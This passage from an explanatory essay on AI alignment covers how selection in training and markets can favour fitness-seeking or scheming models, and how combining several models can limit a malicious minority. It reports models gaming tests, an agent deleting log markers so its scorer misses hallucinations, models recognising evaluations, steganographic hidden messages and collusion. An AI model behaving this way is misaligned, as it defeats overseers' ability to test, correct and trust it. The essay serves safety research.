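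| A mixture of habits | Many small things, such as pleasing the user | Training rewarded each habit | Odd things in unfamiliar situations |

Suppose a coding test has ten tasks. Two of them are too hard to solve honestly, but a program can pass them by storing the expected answers. An aligned model scores 8. A fitness-seeker scores 10 because it aims for a high score, and a schemer does the same because it needs a high score to be selected. A model with a mixture of habits also scores 10 if earlier training rewarded storing answers. If the developer closes the loophole, all four models score 8, so even a test without flaws doesn't favour the aligned one.

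Inoculation prompting is one way to narrow the gap in score between aligned models and models that cheat. Developers tell the model during training that it may cheat, so cheating doesn't go against its instructions. An aligned model can then cheat too, and score nearly as well as the others.

### What decides between them

When several motives earn the same score, other influences determine which one a model ends up with. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls these influences "implicit priors". One is simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures of motives. But a schemer also has to keep reasoning that high scores are only a means to its real goal. That extra step never changes its behaviour in training, so it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker. These are reasonable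 guesses that haven't been confirmed by measurement.

Mallen later clarified why the distinction matters even though the behaviour in training is the same. People often record that a model cheated on a task without asking why. If it cheated out of a coherent desire for reward, a more capable version could look for entirely new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A model that cheated out of habits that suited the training tasks is much less likely to carry out a plan unlike anything it did in training.

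He also named a large gap in the model. It leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, and he thinks this reflection might turn out to be the main influence on them. Motives could also change during deployment as copies of a model learn from one another. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how one copy might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and spread the goal to other copies through shared memory. No test before deployment would have found that goal, because it didn't exist yet.

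### Counting possible schemers

Another way to guess which motive training will produce is to count the goals that could lead to each. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to gain influence first, so many goals could lead to scheming. Goals that earn a high reward without scheming have to be more specific. If training selects somewhat blindly among high-scoring goals, it seems more likely to produce a schemer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that some version of this argument underlies most of the other reasons for expecting schemers.

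Critics replied with a parody of this argument. A network could memorise its training examples and do anything with new ones, and there are far more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern. By the same reasoning, trained networks should almost always fail on new data, yet they usually work. The critics argued that both arguments fail because they treat every possibility as equally likely without justification.

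One defence is that the parody counts behaviours when it should count the programs that produce them. Many programs draw the same straight line, since each can include extra parts that do nothing. Counting programs favours simple patterns, which matches what happens in practice. But the defence then needs a separate argument that schemers are simpler than other models.

Carlsmith's own defence is more modest. If all you know about Bob is that he ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, Chinese is a sensible guess. If you learn that Bob loves Mexican food, the count hardly matters. Similarly, *Scheming AIs* says that active selection against schemers during training might quickly overcome a count in their favour.

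A little arithmetic shows how quickly. Suppose schemers outnumber other models 99 to 1, and in each round of selection a schemer is 10% less likely to survive, perhaps because its extra reasoning costs it some performance. After n rounds the odds are

99 × 0.9ⁿ

and they reach even after about 44 rounds. If the disadvantage is only 1%, it takes about 457 rounds. If schemers score exactly as well as everyone else, the odds never change, and if they score better by exploiting flaws in the test, selection makes them more common still. The initial count therefore matters less than whether the evaluator's score puts schemers at any disadvantage.

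### Removing the misaligned models that show

Fitness-seekers differ in what exactly they want. Redwood Research describes one kind that wants a high reward on the current episode, which usually means the current task. A second kind cares only about the return on its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount on later rewards. These two behave identically if the only reward comes at the end of the task and there is no discount. A third kind, the deployment influence-seeker, has the goal of being the model that people end up using, and will give up reward now to achieve it.

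The first kind should be fairly easy to notice. A developer could run an "honest test" by truthfully offering a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developer will then reject it. An influence-seeker or a schemer would decline the offer to stay undetected. The test works only if the model believes the offer.

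Suppose a population of 1,000 models contains 100 aligned models, 600 reward-seekers and 300 influence-seekers or schemers. An honest test catches 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the other models.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 100 |
| Reward-seekers | 600 | 60 |
| Influence-seekers and schemers | 300 | 300 |
| Share aligned | 10% | 22% |
| Share of misaligned models that hide | 33% | 83% |

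The test was worth running, since a random survivor is twice as likely to be aligned as a random model was before the test. But most of the remaining misaligned models hide their misalignment, so running the same test again will remove few of them.

If the developer trains models against the honest test instead of rejecting those that fail, a reward-seeker may learn not to believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that leaving the test out of training isn't enough to prevent problems like this, because other changes to training can also make models more inclined to game tests or avoid notice. If every new model fails the test, the developer has to deploy a visibly misaligned model, train against the warning signs, or fall behind competitors.

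Some developers may well choose to deploy fitness-seekers, which have advantages over schemers. They may be easy to satisfy, and one copy has no particular reason to protect another. According to Redwood Research, current models already hard-code answers, train on test sets and play down problems to score well. The near-term danger is that fitness-seekers do good work only where someone can check it. It is much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a safety plan is sound, so a population selected on checkable results could produce safety research that looks excellent but is wrong.

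### Why copying whole models rewards aiming at selection

PBT adds a second level of selection to gradient descent, which can change what models learn even when the score stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
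|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward. The researchers trained agents to care only about the current reward, so defecting was the intended behaviour. Agents trained by gradient descent alone learned to defect. The incentive to invest in future reward still existed, but this training method kept it from showing in the agents' behaviour.

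When Krueger and colleagues added PBT, the agents often learned to cooperate. If an agent cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

p/2 − ½

or −0.05 for an agent that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that does so 10% of the time. Gradient descent pushes both agents towards defecting, because it compares the actions available at one moment. PBT compares whole agents, and the cooperator arrives at each scoring with the benefit of its own past behaviour. So PBT copies it.

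This was more common when PBT copied more often and when populations were larger, since larger populations were more likely to contain an unusual agent for PBT to copy. It even happened when PBT copied after every step, before an investment could pay off. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward tends to be higher.

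The mechanism that favoured cooperation would also favour any other way of changing the world that improves later scores. In a second experiment, small networks recommended news articles to simulated users and earned points for predicting what the users would click. A network could raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted further and the user base changed sooner. Above 60% accuracy, PBT caused more of this change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. If PBT were used to select chatbots on user satisfaction over a month, it might similarly copy those that made users easier to please.

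The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent collects the benefit of its investment. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten agents and copying at every step it still reached 20% in some cases. Context swapping didn't work well for the news recommender. Populations aren't the only cause of cooperation, since Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs without a population.

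When PBT copies a model, it also copies motives that did nothing to earn the score, whereas gradient descent strengthens whatever was active when the reward came. Suppose a model has one motive that is active on coding tasks and another that is active in conversation. Under PBT, each benefits when the model does well at anything, because they survive or disappear together. Under gradient descent, a motive that could influence its own training would do best by earning reward on its own tasks and letting the model fail on the other motive's tasks.

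To test whether a model is reasoning about how the developer trains it, the developer could in principle label some tasks as counting towards copying and others as counting towards gradient updates. A model that consistently scores higher on the first group is probably reasoning this way, but such a model could also fake the test result.

### Competition among developers

A developer can choose how a training run copies its models, but no single developer controls which models the wider market copies. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection applies to AI development as a whole, because AI systems vary, companies imitate successful designs, and unsuccessful designs disappear. If competition is fierce, companies will also weaken safety measures that require money or time.

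Hendrycks argued that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own design at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its own not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and others will copy it. This could happen quickly, because a new version of an AI can appear in far less time than a human generation. He concluded that the most influential AIs would probably be selfish, even if some developers built good ones. He proposed designing AIs' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

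One reply is that a trait can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without being selfish in the everyday sense. A parent's love for a child, for example, is unselfish but spreads the parent's genes. Caring about people could spread among AIs, because people are more likely to buy and keep an AI that really cares about them and to switch off one that doesn't. People similarly breed guide dogs for temperament.

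This reply works only if buyers can tell real concern from an imitation. A selfish AI that knows what buyers want can fake concern while it is being watched and stop when it isn't. The disagreement is therefore partly about how good the market's evaluators will be. Users' approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update isn't encouraging, although OpenAI withdrew it within days. Hendrycks himself accepts that strong coordination could restrain natural selection.

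### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied how good the evaluator has to be. In the simulation, each model is a set of beliefs. Each belief b has a signal a(b), which is how good it looks on an alignment test, and a value v(b), which is how good its effects really are. Both follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm, meaning that a(b) > 0 and v(b) < 0.

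Before any selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This follows from geometry. Two correlated variables with bell-curve distributions can be treated as measurements of a round cloud of points along two directions separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The points that are positive in the first direction and negative in the second form a wedge with that angle. The wedge's share of the full circle is arccos(ρ)/2π, which equals the formula above.

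| Correlation between signal and value | Deceptive share before selection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% |
| 0.8 | 10.2% |
| 1 | 0% |

Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F depends on the signals of those beliefs. The program then picks each parent for the next generation with probability proportional to exp(βF), where β is the selection pressure. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to be picked at β = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

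With a correlation of zero, the deceptive share rose from the expected 25% to an average of 35%. That makes sense, because selection removes beliefs that look bad and keeps those that look good, whether or not they are good. With a perfect correlation, the share stayed at zero. The final test score was roughly 0.4 at every correlation, so nobody could have told from the scores alone whether a population had good models or many deceptive beliefs.

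Selection pressure mattered much less in this first version. Stronger pressure brought the population to its final state sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. Without new beliefs, selection can only choose among the starting models, and the differences between those that remain soon disappear.

Mutation changes this by replacing some inherited beliefs with random ones from a common pool, which in practice might correspond to fine-tuning on new data. At β = 15, mutation raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. Average true value, however, fell slightly as β went from 1 to 15, from −0.058 to −0.083. Eicher also suggests that when questions activate similar beliefs together, beliefs that look bad can survive alongside ones that look good.

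The mutation runs drew beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive. In an earlier set of runs with these clusters, the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs and the final deceptive share was 32%, which he calls troubling. But the final share counts every belief that looks good and does harm, including those from the neutral cluster. That cluster is centred only slightly above zero on both numbers, so it contains many such beliefs. If its spread were 0.5 in each direction, for example, about 28% of its beliefs would count as deceptive from the start. So part of the gap between 10% and 32% existed before selection began. When the deceptive cluster supplied half the beliefs, the final share was 55%, only slightly higher.

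Finally, Eicher tried several remedies, including repeatedly changing the test to target deceptive beliefs that have become common and gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. The table shows how the final results differed from those of an unchanged test.

| Remedy | Change in test score | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
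| Improving the evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

Improving the evaluator cut the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, and the combination cut it by 9. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether the combination needs all its parts. The test score fell by a negligible amount under the combination (p = 0.55), although Eicher concludes that the combination significantly improved the score, true value and deceptive share.

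Eicher treats the lower score under a better evaluator as a serious drawback, because low-scoring models attract less business. The lower score may be good for alignment, since a better evaluator should stop rewarding beliefs that only look good. However, the beliefs in the simulation are pairs of random numbers, and its models can't reason about the test or recognise it. The results help us see how a flawed score behaves over many generations, but we can't use them to predict how common deceptive models will be.

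### Organisms that played dead

Populations have evolved to recognise a test without any reasoning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects examples of evolution surprising its experimenters. In one, the researcher Charles Ofria was working with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied faster than its parent.

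This worked for a while, but then the organisms began to copy themselves faster. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying themselves, so they looked harmless in the test while still copying quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that suddenly outpaced its ancestors.

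This was purely the effect of selection across a population, since nobody trained the organisms to deceive and they had no goals. The warning sign was that the population kept getting faster even though every member had passed a test meant to prevent that. A developer could look for the same sign by comparing models' test results with their behaviour in real use.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent example with language models is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a program that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of the agents it has produced and grows a branching tree from them, so it can explore several lines of development at once.

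*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports an experiment that used the system it describes to reduce tool-use hallucination, in which an agent claims to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, but hasn't. For each task, a scoring function searched the agent's logs for markers that show when it uses a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, but at most 1 if it hallucinated.

One agent reached an average of 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored highly by removing the markers from the logs, although it had been instructed not to change them. The scoring function could then no longer detect hallucinations, so it scored the agent as if it had none. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring functions, but it can still happen when the functions are hidden.

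Here too the program selected across a population, and a cheating agent with a high score could have become the ancestor of many others. The code change that raised the score also removed the evidence behind it, which was a warning sign. The researchers had a record of each modification, so they could find the one responsible. It would be sensible to keep the logging somewhere the agents can't edit.

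### How well models recognise tests

Today's language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in twelve models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation served a practical need or measured the AI's performance. Different questions work best for different models, so the researchers chose up to five for each model from a list of 20. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that classed it as a test.

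Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random one from real use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, and all three developers have since released newer ones. (The Claude models also differ in size, so their improvement isn't only a matter of age.)

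Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is fairly sure that nobody is testing it, and that its confidence in this is normally distributed, with the same spread in tests and in real use. If it sets its threshold so that it misbehaves in 1% of tests, an AUROC of 0.76 for telling tests from real use lets it misbehave in about 9% of real situations. An AUROC of 0.89 raises that to about 28%, so the model can misbehave about three times as often in real use with the same risk of failing a test.

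That calculation assumes that a model uses its ability this way, but Li and colleagues did not test whether any of these models does. They asked the models directly, and they consider the results an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, as long as the models answer honestly. The comparison between models is also rough, because all the judges, whatever their own family, rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Differences in which model wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, enough to change the ranking.

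There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. They also report Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. None of these studies involved selection across a population, since each examined finished models or a single model during training. But a developer who selects on a recognisable test gives an advantage to any model that recognises it and adjusts its behaviour.

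The most visible warning sign is a model writing in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The absence of such remarks proves little, because models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time and may still recognise them. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish how recognisable each safety test is along with its results. In a population, it would also help to check whether the members that score best on an alignment test are the ones that recognise it most reliably.

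In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. This wasn't selection across a population, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not copying the best ones into a new generation. The warning sign was that the agents put effort into the scorer instead of the task. In a population, that is a reason to remove a member before copying it, even if it has the highest score.

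## Combining models so that a bad minority cannot decide

If some models behave well only when they recognise a test, a developer may end up with several finished models and no reliable way to tell which are safe. The developer can still use all of them, as long as the rule for combining their outputs doesn't let one bad model determine the result.

Choosing the most impressive answer from a group of models can mean choosing a malicious model's answer, because that model may also be the most capable or may try hardest to impress. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) illustrates this risk with an example from cryptography. The US standards agency NIST adopted a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which by the paper's account looked like the most elegant design available. Years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had built a back door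 into the generator.

Careful inspection doesn't always solve this. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image or text, a technique called steganography, and researchers have proved that nobody can detect some of these messages from the output alone. A security hole planted in a long program can be just as hard to find.

Choosing a model at random to answer each query gives no advantage to models with impressive output, but it exposes users to the risks of every model in the group. If two of three models never give an unsafe answer and the third always does, users get an unsafe answer a third of the time.

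### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues start from the case where two models independently write exactly the same answer. It is reasonable to use that answer even if one of the models is malicious, because the other would have written it too. Long answers almost never match exactly, so their method, consensus sampling, compares probabilities. A language model's probability of writing a given text can be calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. A model that hides a message gives its own encoded text a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

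Suppose there are k models and the developer believes that at least s of them are safe.

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

The developer doesn't have to know which models are safe, or even define what makes an answer unsafe. In the following example, two of three models are safe (s = 2), A and B are harmless answers, and U is unsafe.

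| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of being drawn | Average of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 36.7% | 0.25 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 36.7% | 0.25 | 68% |
| U | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 26.7% | 0 | 0% |

Consensus sampling never returns U, whereas choosing a model at random returns it 26.7% of the time. Each round has a 50% chance of producing an answer, so with R = 5 the procedure abstains 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time and otherwise returns A or B equally often.

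Model 3 can't get U accepted by changing its own probabilities, but it can raise the abstention rate. If it gives U a probability of 1, each round succeeds only 40% of the time, and the rate rises to 7.8%.

### Why the risk is bounded

The chance that a round returns y is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it. The chance of drawing y is the average of all k probabilities, which cancels the denominator in step 3. That leaves

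g(y) = average of the s smallest probabilities given to y

There are at most R rounds, so the procedure returns y with a probability of at most R · g(y). Adding this up over every unsafe answer gives

P(unsafe) ≤ R · Σ g(y), summed over all unsafe y

For each y, the s smallest probabilities have an average no higher than that of any other s models, including the s models that are safest overall. Putting those models' probabilities into the sum can only increase it, so

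P(unsafe) ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models)

This holds for every prompt and every definition of "unsafe". Suppose Models 1 and 2 each give U a probability of 1%, taken from their most likely answer. The bound is then 5%, and the procedure returns U about 1.9% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing a model at random.

The bound is useful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R. Kalai and colleagues think the bound suits misalignment, because a safe model should almost never plant a back door by accident. It suits jailbreaks less well, because some work on many models at once.

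With s = k, the procedure accepts everything and amounts to picking a model at random. With s = 1, the bound holds as long as one model is safe, but a single hostile model can force abstention by giving every normal answer a probability near zero.

The same reasoning limits how much a hostile minority can communicate. It can influence only which of R candidates from the safe models the procedure returns, or whether the procedure abstains. These R + 1 outcomes can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2 bits for R = 3.

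### What determines how often it abstains

If Z is the sum of g(y) over all possible answers, each round succeeds with probability Z, and the procedure abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

Z depends mainly on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. Models 1 and 2 have an overlap of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. When two of three models are safe, the third can't lower Z below half their overlap, which is 0.4 in this example. Z was exactly 0.4 when Model 3 gave U a probability of 1.

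If the overlap is only 0.2, Z could be as low as 0.1, and five rounds would end in abstention up to 59% of the time. Allowing 22 rounds brings that below 10%, but weakens the guarantee from five times the safe models' risk to ten times. The limit doesn't rise to 22 times because the proof also caps it at 1/Z, which is ten when Z is 0.1, however many rounds there are.

The cap on rounds therefore matters most when the models hardly agree. If Z is 0.001, continuing until the procedure accepts something could multiply the risk by 1,000. Stopping after five rounds limits the increase to a factor of five, but the procedure then abstains 99.5% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can reduce either abstention or worst-case risk without increasing the other.

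Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Suppose writing an answer involves 100 independent choices between two equally good phrasings, and one safe model picks the first 60% of the time while another picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 80% on a single choice but about 4% over the whole answer. With a hostile third model, the procedure could abstain about 90% of the time at R = 5, even though the safe models differ only in phrasing. Real models may overlap more, because a model often continues in the style the text already has. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by the same method had little overlap.

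Short, constrained answers are much easier to combine, since two models that agree on a yes-or-no question overlap almost completely. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer, or training all the models to stay close to a common reference. These changes could also make the models more likely to share faults, and combining models does not filter out a fault that all of them have.

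### Tests with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images with hidden credit card numbers. For each of 30 prompts, two sources sampled normally from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third used the same model to hide an invented 20-digit number in its images. The third source's 150 images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all of them.

Choosing a source at random gives an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned such an image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

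The test was also easy, and the researchers describe it as a sanity check. The two safe sources were the same model with the same settings, so they overlapped completely. The hostile source gave its own image a probability of one and every other image zero, which made its image easy to reject. In a separate simulation with random strings of 64 bits, the method suppressed long hidden messages much better than short ones. A one-bit message appears in half of all safe outputs by chance, so comparison with the safe models provides no basis for rejecting it.

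The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so small leaks can add up across prompts. At 2 bits per answer, a hostile model could in the worst case leak the 67 bits of a credit card number over 34 answers.

### What abstention costs

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used four mathematics tests to measure the downside of abstention under a simpler rule, where a panel of four models from different families answers only when all four agree.

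| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Share answered if all must agree | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

Out of 1,000 OlympiadBench questions, the panel would avoid about 226 wrong answers and withhold about 240 right ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. But unanimous panels were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, which *LLMs as a Jury* attributes to shared errors. Requiring more agreement can't prevent those errors, because the panel is already unanimous.

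Abstention can also be harmful. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a system that is driving a car or running a power grid has to do something, and stopping may be dangerous. If many systems use similar models, they might all stop at the same moment.

### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which removes abstention. It runs the same R rounds but records every rejected answer and its chance of acceptance. If all R rounds fail, it enters a trace phase, where it shortlists up to s rejected answers with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the n models gave it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

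The bound on risk then has an extra term:

P(unsafe) ≤ R · μ + (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ

Here μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The proof assumes that most of the models are safe, that Z is above zero and that there are enough rounds to make the extra term negligible. The paper derives Z > 0 from the safe majority, but a safe majority doesn't guarantee it. With three models, for example, Z is zero if the two safe ones never give the same answers and the third gives only unsafe ones. Even when Z is positive, it can be so small that nearly every prompt reaches the trace phase, and then the bound is of little use.

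In the example with A, B and U, the trace phase begins 3.1% of the time. U makes the shortlist in about 23% of trace phases, and it then wins because Model 3 gives it 0.8 and no model gives A or B more than 0.6. The method therefore returns U about 0.7% of the time, while consensus sampling never does.

In the paper's experiments, the "safe rate" was the share of all runs that returned an answer from a safe model, so abstentions lower the safe rate of consensus sampling. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs that returned an answer from an unsafe model.

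| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Minority unsafe | Reliable version | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
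| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. Consensus sampling also did badly under collusion, because unsafe models wrote over 90% of the few answers it gave. These figures don't measure how many answers were harmful, since an unsafe model can write a harmless answer. Another limitation is that the researchers simulated the unsafe models by altering the safe models' probabilities.

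In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) avoid abstention by combining models one token at a time. They take several datasets for the same task, collected by different suppliers, and fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each. In the simplest version, they score each token by the lowest probability any copy gives it, then scale the scores up into probabilities that add to one. For example, if two copies give a useful token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its score is 0.8, but if they give a token from a planted slogan 0.95 and 0.01, its score is 0.01. They then train a fresh copy of the model on the answers generated this way, so users need to run only one model.

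In experiments with planted phrases, hidden preferences and bad medical advice, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour and kept what the datasets were meant to teach. Narang and colleagues assume that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any single fault. Scaling also weakens the protection when the copies disagree. If they share only 5% of their probability, scaling multiplies every token's score by 20, including any harmful token's.

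### Asking a person instead of abstaining

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) made better use of disagreement in an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator learns to act like a person, the demonstrator, and asks that person what to do whenever its models of the person disagree.

The imitator starts with a large collection of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the models that predicted the action and lower the weight of the others. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With a smaller α, it keeps more models.

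For each action a, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any kept model gives it:

P(imitator takes a) = min P(demonstrator takes a | model), over all kept models

These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose three kept models say that the demonstrator would send an email with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5, and would otherwise wait. The imitator sends it with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.4.

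As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The true model has to stay in the set for this to work, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it always does with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

where w is its prior weight.

Asking has a subtler effect on risk. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the demonstrator may then choose the same action, so the action's total probability can be up to 1 + θ times what it would have been with the demonstrator alone. That is a small increase for one step, but 100 steps at θ = 0.1 could in the worst case multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by about 14,000. The guarantee therefore depends on asking becoming rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

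|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. This allows the imitator to keep asking forever, but less and less often. They also prove that if an event would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is a limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The limit falls towards zero as the event becomes rarer, though much more slowly than the event's own probability.

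They illustrate the method with an invented travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of her preferences, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client ever quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula for θ³ gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the guarantee is extremely loose in this case.

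The method assumes that the original collection contains the true model and that someone can set α well below that model's prior weight, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results and accept that in many real settings no model would match the demonstrator exactly.

### Does this stop deceptive models?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced the method on the Alignment Forum. It addresses the threat of a treacherous model, which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when a false prediction would help it take control. If the true model is still in the set, it gives the harmful action a low probability, so the imitator will most likely ask the demonstrator, whose answer then counts against the treacherous model.

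Readers objected that this could take far too many questions. If a million treacherous models each wait for a different moment, the imitator may have to ask a million times. One reader sketched a rule for simple cases in which the number of questions is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

where ε is the total prior weight of treacherous models and δ is that of the true one. If ε is 1% and δ is 0.01%, that is about a hundred questions. But if the prior favours short programs, and treacherous models can be written with 100 fewer bits than the true one, the ratio is about 2¹⁰⁰ and the method is hopeless.

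The author expected the true model to be shorter, because a treacherous one must both work out the right answer and decide when to betray. The objector replied that a short program can generate a much longer one, so the honest part of a treacherous model needn't be simpler than the whole. Nobody settled this in the discussion, and doing so would probably require a much better theory of which programs training finds.

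Another objection was that developers don't train models this way. Gradient descent finds one network, while the method needs many plausible models and a weight for each. A developer could approximate them by training a population of networks from different random starts, but these may share errors, in which case none of them serves as the true model. The author agreed and claimed to have solved the problem only "in theory", for ideal Bayesian reasoning. Another reader pointed out that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would have a strong incentive to use something more capable.

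Readers also asked whether deceptive models could coordinate by all imitating the demonstrator perfectly until the true model dropped out of the set, and then betraying together. The author answered that a low enough α makes this very unlikely, as the limit of α/w implies. But a lower α keeps more models in the set, and any model that disagrees can force the imitator to ask the demonstrator.

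## Competition among misaligned models, and the risk of collusion

Consensus sampling needs some safe models in the group. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a group with no aligned model, where the models have different goals and compete to influence what the user does. It proves that under certain conditions the user does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

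### Biases that cancel out

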